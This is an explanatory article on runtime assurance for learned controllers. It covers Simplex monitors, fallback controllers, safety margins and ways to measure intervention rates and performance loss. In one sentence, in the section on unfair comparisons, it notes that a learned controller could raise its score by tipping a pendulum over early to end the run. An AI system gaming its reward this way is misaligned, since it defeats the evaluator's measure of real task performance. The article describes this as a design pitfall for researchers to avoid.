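# The performance cost and conservatism of runtime assurance for learned controllers

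## How runtime assurance works and why it can cost performance

Runtime assurance is a method for safely operating a machine under a controller that nobody has fully verified. A separate component monitors the machine's state and the controller's commands, and overrides any command that would make it impossible to keep the machine safe. The controller may be a human pilot or complex conventional software, but in much current work it is a learned controller, usually a neural network trained to drive or fly.

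Learned controllers perform well but are hard to prove correct. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), designers of commercial aircraft must show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists open environments, uncertain perception and incomplete models among the reasons why testing and verification before deployment always leave a gap. Runtime assurance limits what the learned controller may do rather than proving it correct. Engineers verify the components around the controller, and they don't need to repeat that work each time they retrain the network.

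The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts as an advanced controller built for performance, a baseline controller certified for safety, and a decision module that switches between them. The names vary between papers; plain terms for these parts are learned controller, fallback controller and monitor.

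### One control cycle

A digital controller acts in short cycles, ten per second in one set of simulations by Hobbs and colleagues. At the start of each cycle, sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position, speed and heading. The learned controller uses this state to compute a command, such as an acceleration and a steering rate. Before the command reaches the motors, the monitor uses a mathematical model of the machine to predict what state the command would put it in by the start of the next cycle. The monitor then checks whether the fallback controller could keep the machine safe starting from that state. If so, it passes the command on unchanged; otherwise, it sends the fallback controller's command instead.

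The protection follows by induction. If the machine starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe, then every command that passes the check leads to another such state, as does every command from the fallback controller. A safe option therefore exists at the start of each cycle. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller arrives at its commands, but it does require an accurate model and a fallback that works. Engineers tend to choose a simple fallback. A car can brake to a stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle. The automatic ground collision system on the F-16 rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

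An intervention begins when the monitor replaces the learned controller's command and ends when the learned controller regains control. The return condition determines when that happens, which may be as soon as the next cycle or only after an operator resets the system.

### The recoverable region and the switching boundary

Designers begin with the allowed states, meaning those that break no safety rule at this moment. For two aircraft in formation, the rule might be to stay at least 30 metres apart. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not yet hit the wall, although it will in about 14 milliseconds and no brake can prevent that.

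The recoverable region is the set of allowed states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. If the system starts in state x and follows the fallback controller throughout, it reaches a state φ(t; x) after time t. The state x is recoverable if φ(t; x) is allowed for every t ≥ 0. For a car approaching a wall with braking as its only fallback, the region includes high speeds far from the wall but only low speeds close to it, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

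This definition ties the region to one fallback. A car too close to an obstacle to stop may still have room to swerve, but its state does not count as recoverable if the fallback controller only brakes. Control theorists call the larger set of states from which at least some admissible commands would keep the machine safe the viability kernel. Runtime assurance keeps the learned controller out of any part of this kernel that the fallback cannot handle. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) therefore used a fallback for groups of robots that moves towards safer states as quickly as it can. This lets the designers keep a thinner margin and leave the learned controller in command more often.

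The monitor must act before the limit because of inertia. A monitor that only checked whether the next state was allowed would approve every step of the car's approach, including the one that made a collision unavoidable. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) reject the next-state check for this reason in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

The monitor can act only at the start of a cycle, and the machine may leave the recoverable region before the next one. Designers therefore put the switching boundary, the condition on state and proposed command at which the monitor overrides the learned controller, somewhat inside the region, leaving a margin. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the largest change the state can undergo in a single cycle.

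*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) measured how this allowance affects collisions in simulation. A robot steered like a car had to cross an enclosure with four round obstacles under a controller that deliberately ignored them. When the monitor acted only at the edge of the recoverable region, 5% to 11% of runs avoided collisions, depending on cycle length. When the boundary was moved outward from the obstacles by one worst-case cycle, 67% to 86% did. The monitor had an exact model and perfect state estimates, and Borquez attributes the remaining failures to a safety calculation that still assumed continuous control. Many practitioners instead set the margin by hand, which takes tuning and can forbid more than necessary.

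In a NASA example from *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, a drone follows another and brakes if it comes too close. The distance at which it starts braking allows for the delay between checks. The formal proof of safety also required this delay to be no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

### Two choices in the design of the monitor

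The cycle described so far belongs to a switching monitor, which sends either the learned controller's command or the fallback's. A safety filter instead solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the safe command closest to the proposed one, and sends that. (Some authors, including Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use "safety filter" for both kinds.) Switching is the least restrictive option in principle, because the learned controller keeps full freedom up to the boundary. But if the learned controller keeps commanding motion towards the boundary, the command can jump rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues ran both kinds on a simulated vehicle whose controller commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle, and found the filters slightly more conservative, since a filter begins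 to limit the command before the vehicle reaches the boundary. Sources disagree on whether filters prevent chattering. The Hobbs and Wang papers both credit filters with smooth corrections, while Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chattering among the filters' weaknesses, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. Other designs fall between switching and filtering. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a filter that leaves the command alone until the boundary, then picks the nearest safe one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on work with the VISTA F-16 jet, describes blending the desired and fallback commands continuously, in proportions that depend on how safe the current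 state is.

The monitor also needs a way to detect where the recoverable region ends. An explicit boundary is a formula or table that engineers compute beforehand and the monitor evaluates at run time. This is fast, but the exact region is intractable to compute for complicated machines, so engineers use one that may be much smaller. With an implicit boundary, the monitor simulates the fallback controller forward in every cycle. It checks that the simulated path stays among the allowed states and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as standstill in a clear spot or a holding circle. Implicit boundaries adapt more easily to changing surroundings, but they need more onboard computing, and the forecast becomes less reliable as the simulated path gets longer. On the simple vehicle of Hobbs and colleagues, the two methods gave nearly the same operating region, so the choice matters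 mostly where nobody can compute the exact region. Jäger and colleagues combine the two methods by computing pieces of the region in advance and assembling the relevant ones at run time. Their monitor needed 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The black-box design of Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues relies most on run-time checking. Its monitor stores the last plan that passed its check and uses it whenever no new plan passes in time, so even the fallback controller can remain unverified.

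### What the protection costs

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that their system stays safe with any monitor that accepts the learned controller's plans only if they remain safe forever. But they point out that a monitor that rejects every plan also meets this condition. Under such a monitor, a drone could sit on its landing pad indefinitely without breaking a rule, so a record free of violations doesn't show how good a monitor is. They define an optimal monitor as one that accepts every permanently safe plan. They also require transparency, which means that a learned controller that issues only recoverable commands should stay in control throughout, given a good enough fallback.

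Working monitors fall between these extremes. Conservatism is the extent to which a monitor forbids recoverable states or commands, and permissiveness is its opposite. An intervention is unnecessary if the learned controller's command would have left the system recoverable.

Even a monitor with no conservatism in this sense can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have ended well. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the monitor's test, which often checks the fallback's manoeuvre but not whether the learned controller's own path would have stayed safe. For example, a car steering round a parked van may pass through states from which braking alone could not prevent a collision. A monitor with a braking fallback will stop the swerve, even though it would have succeeded. The interruption is partly justified, because nobody has verified that the learned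 controller will complete the turn. Gatekeeper, one of the methods the paper reviews, reduces this loss by also simulating the learned controller and looking for the latest moment at which the fallback could still take over. The car may then pass through those states if the fallback could safely take over afterwards.

The cost takes three forms: interventions, lost task performance, and manoeuvres never attempted.

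Even when the task resumes afterwards, interventions interrupt the mission, and abrupt ones can wear out actuators or alarm passengers. They also reduce the trust of the people on board. The developers of the F-16 ground collision system ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single false fly-up, an automatic pull-up with no ground to avoid, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. Other machines can tolerate far more false alarms. For example, passengers can usually take the stairs if lift doors keep reopening for no reason.

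Task performance suffers because designers generally do not build the fallback controller to pursue the mission. In the NASA example, the braking drone keeps its distance but may lose its leader. Jäger and colleagues also note that if engineers underestimate the recoverable region, the monitor switches too early and the whole system performs worse. The loss is not necessarily proportional to the number of interventions. A filter might make hundreds of tiny corrections without visibly affecting the task, while a single stop can end the task if the goal lies beyond the switching boundary.

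The performance lost when a controller never attempts a manoeuvre is the hardest to see, because intervention logs don't record it. Slagel and colleagues describe a fixed-wing aircraft confined to a circular airspace. The learned controller flies in an inner circle, and a trusted controller takes over in the ring around it and turns the aircraft back. The ring is permitted airspace, but the learned controller cannot plan a route through it. Pilots using the F-16 system face an equivalent problem, but they can select a setting with thinner buffers for flying low, which reduces protection. A learned controller can do this only if its designers provide such a setting. A learned controller that has adapted to its monitor and keeps well away from the boundary may trigger no interventions and still do much less than the machine safely could.

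## Measuring how often the fallback acts and what it costs

Evaluators usually measure how much runtime assurance reduces performance over a batch of simulated runs, each of which starts from a recorded state and ends in success, a crash or a time-out. In every control cycle they log the machine's state, the command the learned controller proposed and the command that reached the motors. Most of the measures below come from that log. To calculate the reduction, evaluators also need two other sets of runs from the same starting states, one without the monitor and one with only the fallback controller.

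### How often and for how long

The intervention rate per run is the share of runs in which the monitor intervened at least once. The rate per step is the share of control cycles in which it overrode the learned controller. If the monitor overrides one cycle in each of 100 runs, and each run lasts 1,000 cycles, the rate is 100% per run but 0.1% per step. If it instead overrides every cycle of one run and none in the other 99, both rates are 1%.

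Authors also calculate the rate per step in different ways. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of software agents, divides total interventions by total steps across all runs. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), on robotic manipulation, averages over the steps of each run and then over the runs. If one run has 100 steps with 50 overridden and another has 900 steps with none overridden, pooling the steps gives 5%, while averaging the two runs gives 25%. Averaging by run gives short runs more weight, and runs that end in a crash are often short.

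Either rate describes the learned controller and the monitor together. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the rate over the states the machine visits while the monitor is on. The monitor turns the machine away from dangerous states, so the rate doesn't show how often the controller would reach them without it. The paper treats a high rate as a sign that the monitor and the learned controller are misaligned. The cause could be an unsafe controller or an overcautious monitor, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The rate also changes with the monitor's threshold, which is why *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends publishing the monitor's specification and calibration data alongside the rate.

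The number of switches and the dwell time show how the interventions are spread out. For a switching monitor,

share of time under the fallback = (number of interventions × average dwell time) / total time.

Utilisation is the share of time the learned controller is in control. It is 90% for a ten-minute drive with either one 60-second stop or sixty one-second takeovers, though the stop delays the passengers and the repeated takeovers may wear out the brakes. An average dwell time can also hide a few runs in which the learned controller never regained control, so evaluators should report the longest dwell time too and count the interventions still under way when a run ends.

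Utilisation doesn't measure how well the fallback does the task. At 50% utilisation, performance may drop very little if the fallback is almost as good as the learned controller, but the task may take twice as long if the fallback stops the machine.

For safety filters, the share of time the filter is active can be even more misleading, because an active filter may barely change the command. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) tested a filter on a system where a pilot and an automated assistant share control. Across four injected faults, the filter was active 67% to 100% of the time, yet the tracking error stayed within 14% of the pilot's error without the assistant. One fault made the assistant so aggressive that, without the filter, the system became unstable and the error grew by 77%. With the filter on, the error was 13% smaller than when the pilot had sole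 control.

Evaluators of filters therefore also record the size of the correction, which is the distance between the proposed and the executed command. They can average it over all steps or only over the steps with an intervention, and the second average is larger when interventions are rare. Commands in different units, such as degrees of steering and metres per second squared of braking, need scaling before they can be combined. Even after scaling, the size of a correction doesn't show its consequences, since a slight change of heading just before a narrow gap can make the task fail.

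### What happened to the task

Task success is the share of runs that reach the goal. A run that barely finishes counts the same as a quick one, so evaluators also measure completion time or return. Return, a term from reinforcement learning, is the total reward a controller collects in a run. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward.

These measures can give sharply conflicting results, as *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) shows. Its learned controllers steered a simulated spacecraft towards another and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The table compares two groups of these controllers, trained differently but tested with the same switching monitor on.

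| Average per run | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful dockings | 85% | 88% |
| Steps | 349 | 710 |
| Steps with an intervention | 242 | 1 |
| Return | −22.5 | 2.1 |

The groups have almost equal success rates, and group A docks twice as fast. Its return is far lower, though, because the return in these tests included penalties for interventions and for speeding. A reader who saw only the returns might conclude that group A rarely docked. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting task reward and safety penalties separately.

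Average completion time can also mislead. An average over successful runs leaves out the hard cases that failed, while an average over all runs counts an early crash as a fast finish. In the same experiments, another group's unprotected runs ended after 18 steps on average, and none of them docked.

The smallest distance to the hazard shows how much room the system left. A large distance may indicate conservatism or just easy runs. Distance also ignores speed, so a parked car and a speeding one get the same value when they are equally close to a wall. Time to collision, the time until impact if nobody changes course, separates these cases but overstates the danger when the car is about to turn away.

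The distance a machine needs can also change during operation. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must stay 1.90 metres from a person as it moves. With weaker brakes, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and less certain sensing, the required separation grows to about 2.86 metres. A measured distance of 2.0 metres, which was enough before, is then far too short. They also point out that violations can occur between samples, so finding none in the sampled clearances doesn't prove there were none.

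### RTAEval

Many teams write their own scripts for these measurements, which makes results hard to compare. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python tool that runs different monitors through the same scenario and records the same data for each. The user specifies the vehicle, unsafe states, starting conditions, run length, and two controllers. After the run, the tool calculates the share of time each controller was in control, the number of switches, the distance to the unsafe states and to other vehicles, the time to collision, and the time the monitor took to decide.

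Miller and colleagues demonstrated the tool with two monitors. SimRTA simulates a single future path and switches to the fallback if that path enters an unsafe state. ReachRTA computes a set that contains every path the vehicle could take and switches if any of that set is unsafe. The table shows the scenarios and the average time per decision with one controlled vehicle.

| Scenario | Controller under test | Fallback | Hazard | Length | SimRTA | ReachRTA |
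|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, along a line | Full throttle or full brake | Smooth control of gap and speed | Vehicle ahead | 10 s | 0.07 ms | 1.71 ms |
| Aircraft in two dimensions | Conventional feedback control, accelerating | The same, decelerating | Lead aircraft and a building | 20 s | 4.99 ms | 37.10 ms |
| Ground collision avoidance, three dimensions | Conventional feedback control, accelerating | The same, decelerating and pitching up | Lead aircraft and the ground | 40 s | 6.08 ms | 47.65 ms |

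Decision time affects performance indirectly, because a slower monitor needs longer control cycles, which require a wider margin. The simulations advanced in steps of 50 milliseconds. With ten aircraft in two dimensions, SimRTA took 49.8 milliseconds per decision and ReachRTA took 114, so ReachRTA could not have kept up with a real vehicle at that rate on the same computer.

The experiments show that the tool works but give little information about how much either monitor reduces performance. The published results table covers only running times, and the share of time under each controller appears only in an example plot. None of the controllers tested was learned. The cruise control scenario also shows the limits of utilisation as a measure of lost performance, since its fallback follows the vehicle ahead at the intended distance and may do so more smoothly than the controller it replaces.

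### Reference points for lost performance

A score for the protected system needs at least three others beside it. The learned controller without a monitor shows what the machine does when nothing restrains it. The fallback alone shows what remains if the monitor never lets the learned controller act. The score of the best policy that respects the safety limit shows how much of the loss anyone could have avoided. (A policy is a rule that assigns a command to each state.)

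*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines that best policy as the one with the highest expected discounted return among all policies that avoid failure states forever with probability 1. This policy may use the whole viability kernel, whatever the fallback, so comparison with it shows the return lost when a fallback can handle only part of the kernel.

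Here is an invented example. On a task scored by points, the learned controller without a monitor scores 100, the fallback alone 40, the best safe policy 94, and the protected system 80. The protected system has lost 20 points compared with the unprotected controller:

100 − 80 = (100 − 94) + (94 − 80) = 6 + 14.

The safety limit itself accounts for the 6 points, so even a perfect design would lose them. The other 14 come from conservatism or imperfect control. The monitor may intervene too early, the fallback may have a small recoverable region, or the learned controller may perform poorly when interrupted. To separate these causes, the evaluator can keep the learned controller fixed and replace the monitor with a more permissive one that is still safe. If the score rises to 88, the original monitor's extra caution accounted for 8 of the 14 points. The best safe policy scores 54 points more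 than the fallback, and the protected system achieves 40 of those points.

Oh and colleagues note that the best safe policy is hard to find because no practical algorithm can optimise over the safe policies directly. They prove, however, that a controller trained to the optimum with a perfect filter, and then run with the same filter, earns the same return as that policy. A perfect filter changes a command only if the command could take the machine out of the viability kernel. Engineers can compute the kernel numerically for machines with up to about six continuous state variables, and have to approximate it beyond that.

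In practice, an evaluator trains a controller with the most permissive safe monitor available and uses its score to estimate the best score achievable safely. If training stops early or the monitor is too strict, the estimate is too low and the design looks better than it is. With an estimate of 90 instead of 94, 10 points of the loss would seem unavoidable for safety, and only 10 would be attributed to the system instead of 14.

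The unprotected score is not a reliable upper limit either, since a learned controller may be far from the best possible one. Oh and colleagues trained controllers with and without a filter in a simulated task that rewarded a car for circling quickly inside a square wall, and the one trained with the filter scored higher. The subtraction still works in such cases, but the first term may be negative and no longer measures the performance lost to safety. The unprotected score also depends on how the evaluator treats crashes. If the simulation lets a car drive through a wall and keep collecting points, the comparison counts those points as performance lost to the monitor, even though no real car could earn them.

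### Identifying unnecessary interventions

An evaluator can use simulation to check whether an intervention was necessary. They restore the state saved just before the intervention, apply the rejected command for one cycle, and then let the fallback controller take over. If the machine stays within the allowed states and reaches a state already known to be safe, the intervention was unnecessary.

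The simulator for this test must be more accurate than the monitor's model, because replaying the moment with the same model and margin would only reproduce the monitor's decision. When wind or sensor noise affects the outcome, the evaluator has to replay the moment under many disturbances. If the system must withstand every disturbance within certain bounds, a single crash among a thousand replays is enough to justify the intervention.

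Whether an intervention counts as necessary can depend on whether the replay hands over to the brakes or lets the learned controller continue to the end. For the car swerving round a parked van, handing over to the brakes ends in a collision, so the intervention counts as necessary. If the learned controller continues, the replay may end safely, and the intervention would then count as unnecessary. Evaluators should say which replay they ran, because the two can give quite different rates of necessary intervention.

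An evaluator cannot answer either question from field logs alone, because the intervention prevents the outcome that the evaluator needs to observe. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem when a human operator takes the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The simulation uses the real movements of the car and other road users up to the takeover, then predicts the next few seconds. The real movements make it more realistic than an entirely artificial scenario, but the outcome after the takeover point is still a prediction.

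Yang and colleagues show that an evaluator can bound the failure rate without such a simulation. Suppose k of n runs end in a known failure, and m end in an intervention that leaves it unknown whether the run would have failed. The share of runs that would have failed without protection is then between k/n and (k + m)/n. With 500 runs, no known failures and 12 such interventions, the share is between 0% and 2.4%. Labelling the 12 interventions "precautionary" doesn't narrow the range, because the label isn't evidence that those runs would have ended safely.

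### Zero events in a limited number of runs

That range describes only the runs in the sample. Evaluators estimating the rate in future runs also have to allow for chance, even when they have observed no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evaluating medical treatments, recommends it for samples larger than 30. After 1,000 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

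The same limit applies when no interventions occur. It also explains why engineers prove that the monitor is safe and use simulation mainly to measure how much it reduces performance. To show by testing alone that failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, they would need about three billion hours without a failure.

The rule assumes that the evaluator can detect every failure and that the runs are independent, so a thousand overlapping segments of one long drive don't count as a thousand runs. Interventions with unknown outcomes also weaken the conclusion. For 500 clean runs, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. Yang and colleagues calculate that the limit rises to about 3.9% if 12 of the 500 runs ended in interventions and the evaluator cautiously counts them all as failures.

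### Unfair comparisons

Even careful measurements mislead if the protected and unprotected controllers face different conditions. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published studies of safe reinforcement learning using the original code. They found inconsistencies that made the problem easier for the safe methods. After they accounted for these inconsistencies, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

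In some comparisons, only the safe method starts from easier states. A spacecraft that always starts at rest and far from its target has less to learn than one that may start anywhere, whether or not it has a monitor. Drawing every method's starting states from the same distribution removes this advantage.

In other comparisons, the unprotected controllers had to learn from failures that no real machine could recover from. A crude simulation may let a vehicle carry on after a crash, so the controller has to learn to drive away from a wreck as well as do its task. Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending the run at a crash but not at a recoverable violation, such as exceeding a speed limit. In one of their tests, the controller had to keep a pendulum within about one radian of upright, and the run ended as soon as it tipped further. They also added a constant to the reward to make most of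 its values positive. With mostly negative rewards, a controller could have improved its score by tipping the pendulum over quickly to end the run.

They also found studies that tuned the training settings of the safe method but left those of the ordinary method at their defaults, so the difference in results may reflect the tuning effort. The length of training can distort a comparison in a similar way. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, an established method for learning under safety constraints scored much lower than filtered training after the same number of simulated steps, but on one of the two tasks it caught up with longer training. Comparing the methods after equal training shows which learns faster, and a reader could easily mistake that difference in speed for a difference in what each can ultimately achieve.

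Results from a single random seed are especially suspect. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. With identical settings, one seed can produce a good controller and another a useless one. A good result from a single training run, or the best of several, may therefore be luck. Hamilton and colleagues cite a minimum of five seeds and used ten for each configuration in their 880-agent study. They tested each trained controller 100 times, with the monitor on and off.

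Stress tests also don't predict how often the protection will interrupt a well-trained controller in ordinary use, though they do show whether it works under difficult conditions. The filter that was active 67% to 100% of the time in shared control faced deliberately injected faults, and the robot in Borquez's collision tests had a controller designed to ignore obstacles. The rate in ordinary use depends on the mix of conditions. Yang and colleagues give an example with four types of conditions, in which a system succeeds in 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of runs. When the hardest type grows from 5% to 20% of the workload, mostly replacing the easiest, overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, although the system hasn't changed.

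## How safety margins restrict the learned controller

A monitor doesn't have to interrupt a learned controller that behaves well. Mehmood and colleagues prove this for their black-box design with their transparency theorem. The theorem has three conditions, and whenever the monitor intervenes, at least one has failed.

In each cycle of this design, the learned controller proposes a command, and a fallback planner extends it into a plan, a finite list of commands that starts with the proposed one. The monitor either accepts the new plan or keeps the stored one, and the machine executes the next command in the selected plan. A plan is permanently safe if the machine stays in allowed states while it carries out the list and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur. A command is recoverable if at least one permanently safe plan begins with it. "Recoverable" is broader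 here than in the definition of the recoverable region, because it includes commands whose only permanently safe plans are ones the fallback planner would never produce.

According to the theorem, the learned controller's command reaches the machine in every cycle if

- the learned controller issues only recoverable commands,
- the planner finds a permanently safe plan beginning with the proposed command whenever one exists, and
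- the monitor accepts every permanently safe plan and no others.

The proof considers a single cycle, and the same reasoning holds in every cycle. Since the proposed command is recoverable, at least one permanently safe plan begins with it, and the planner finds one of these. The monitor accepts the plan, and the machine executes its first command, which is the learned controller's. If there are disturbances, a single plan has to work against all the possible ones, because they can't be known in advance.

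An intervention is necessary when the learned controller issues a command from which the system cannot recover. Shortcomings in the planner or the monitor cause unnecessary interventions. A planner that can only brake will miss a safe swerve, and one that uses numerical optimisation may stop before it finds a plan that exists. The monitor may reject a safe plan because its margin is too wide or because its check takes too long, so a slow computer can cause an intervention even when the controller has made no error.

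The definition of a safe plan can also be too narrow. It includes plans in which an aircraft circles forever by repeating one turning command, but excludes a holding pattern with straight legs, which requires a repeating series of commands. Mehmood and colleagues say they could extend the definition to cover such plans.

### What a margin is made of

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) derives clearance rules for a wheeled robot that brakes along its current path when it has no other safe option. The robot may accelerate or choose a new path only if the nearest obstacle is beyond a certain distance. The paper proves, using a theorem prover, that the robot never drives into anything as long as real conditions stay within the assumed limits.

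The table applies their formulas to a robot travelling at v = 1 m/s that can accelerate at A = 1 m/s² and brake at b = 1 m/s². T is the longest time between two control decisions, and V is the highest speed of any obstacle. Each row includes the allowances from the rows above it.

| Allowance | Change to the formula | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | v²/(2b) | 0.50 m |
| 0.05 s between decisions | add (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) | 0.60 m |
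| Position uncertain by 0.05 m | add 0.05 m | 0.65 m |
| Speed uncertain by 0.1 m/s | replace v with v + 0.1 | 0.77 m |
| Brakes may work at only 80% | replace b with 0.8b | 0.93 m |
| Obstacles may approach at 1 m/s | add V × the longest time to stop | 2.42 m |

The error sizes are invented. Mitsch and colleagues also proved the rules separately for position, speed and brake errors, so the combined figures are illustrations, not verified limits.

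Even a monitor with perfect information would need the first half metre of clearance, because this fallback can only brake. Stronger brakes shorten that distance, and at 2 m/s² the clearance in the second row falls from 0.60 to 0.33 metres. A fallback that can also steer would be able to recover from more states.

Some fallback controllers work only near one operating point, such as level flight at a fixed speed. If the fallback consists only of such a controller, the monitor has to keep the machine within the small region where it works. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a planner that steers the machine into that region before handing over to the local controller, so the machine can operate anywhere from which the planner can bring it back. Jäger and colleagues describe a related approach that replaces a single fallback with several subsystems to reduce conservatism.

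#### Delay between decisions

The delay term covers a robot that starts accelerating at its maximum rate, A, just after a decision. Before the next decision, it travels Tv + AT²/2 and gains speed AT. Braking from the higher speed adds A/b times that distance to the stopping distance, which gives the formula in the table. The delay term is 0.10 metres with a cycle of 0.05 seconds and 1.25 metres with a cycle of 0.5 seconds.

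Engineers can reduce the allowance by shortening the cycle or by making the monitor check the command the controller proposed. If that command only holds the current speed, the half-second allowance falls from 1.25 to 0.50 metres. Mitsch and colleagues also verified the version that checks the proposed command. They point out that always assuming full acceleration makes the robot brake hard where slight braking would have been enough, so it may arrive later and give passengers a rougher ride.

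Safety filters need a similar allowance because their usual formulas assume that the controller updates its command continuously. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that it is easy to construct cases where these formulas fail if the controller holds each command for a full cycle. Designers compensate by requiring a stronger correction. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) defines a "controller margin" to compare how much different methods add. A larger margin forces the machine to correct harder in the same state. The fallback also holds each command until the next update, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) redefines the recoverable region to account for this.

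#### Errors in sensors and models

A position error adds the same distance to the safety margin at any speed, but a speed error adds more as the robot goes faster, because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. With full braking and stationary obstacles, an uncertainty of 0.1 m/s adds about 0.12 metres at 1 m/s and 0.22 metres at 2 m/s, so a more accurate speed sensor helps a fast robot more than a slow one.

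Errors also grow when the monitor predicts further ahead. In a simulation by Mehmood and colleagues, robots that must stay 1.7 units apart follow plans of 12 steps, each 0.3 seconds long. A velocity error of 0.1 units per second shifts a robot's predicted position by 0.36 units by the end of the plan. The plan is a fixed list of commands, so nothing corrects the error along the way. Shorter plans would reduce this growth, as would a fallback that measures the robot's position and adjusts as it goes.

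Disturbances accumulate in the same way. In another test, the position and velocity of each robot could change unpredictably by up to 0.02 in every step. If all the disturbances push in the same direction, the position is off by about 0.64 units in each coordinate after 12 steps, and the monitor has to allow for that error.

For the braking robot, the main model error is in how well the brakes work. Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot that accelerates on good ground and then brakes on a slippery patch, so the formula combines full acceleration with weakened braking. Engineers can maintain the brakes, or they can measure the grip of the current surface and use that value instead of the worst one the robot might meet.

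Allowing for moving obstacles adds the most clearance in the table, because an obstacle may keep approaching until the robot has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues calculated the top speeds that their rules allow in a corridor with obstacles 1.25 metres from the robot, and in a doorway with obstacles 0.25 metres away. The results below use the same acceleration, braking and cycle time as the table, but assume no measurement errors.

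| Place | Obstacles never move | Obstacles may move at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| Doorway | 0.61 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

A robot with twice the acceleration and braking but a cycle of 0.1 seconds is allowed to pass through the doorway at 0.63 m/s if nothing else moves. If obstacles can move at 2 m/s, its permitted speed is zero, so the task is impossible even though the robot would fit through the door.

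Much of this loss comes from treating door frames as if they could move. Mitsch and colleagues verified a rule that gives each obstacle its own maximum speed, which is zero for a wall. The robot must then reliably tell walls from people, because it will leave too little room for a person it mistakes for a wall.

The clearance also depends on the definition of safety. The rules above require only that the robot has stopped before anything hits it. A stricter rule also requires enough room for the other party to stop. For someone moving at 1 m/s who takes half a second to react and slows at 1 m/s², the stricter rule adds a metre to the clearance.

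#### Simplified shapes

Monitors often replace complicated regions with simple shapes that they can check quickly. To simplify their proofs, Mitsch and colleagues first used a square around the robot instead of a circle. An obstacle near a corner can then count as too close at up to √2 times the necessary distance, or about 41% farther away.

Ignoring the shape of the path can make the safety margin much too large. In the paper's example, a robot with a reaction time of one second drives at 4 m/s in a circle with a circumference of 2 metres. The simple rule allows for the 4 metres it travels in that second, but the robot never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started. The paper therefore adds a test that measures the distance from the obstacle to the circle. This test is too strict when a slow robot follows a large circle and the obstacle is near a distant part of it, so the final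 rule accepts a path that passes either this test or the simple one.

Recoverable regions that involve several variables raise the same problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common method for machines with linear dynamics. An optimisation program computes a fallback controller and an ellipsoid of states that satisfy every safety constraint, and the monitor can check with a single formula whether a state lies inside the ellipsoid. Jäger and colleagues note that fixed ellipsoids are conservative for machines with nonlinear dynamics.

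An ellipsoid can leave out much of the true region when the system has many variables. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle covers 79% of its area, but the largest ellipsoid inside a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of its volume. The missing states are in the corners, where several variables are near their limits at once. A learned controller may rarely need those states, so the lost volume doesn't directly measure lost performance. If it does need them, engineers can use a more detailed shape, which takes more computation.

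### How narrow a gap can a rover enter?

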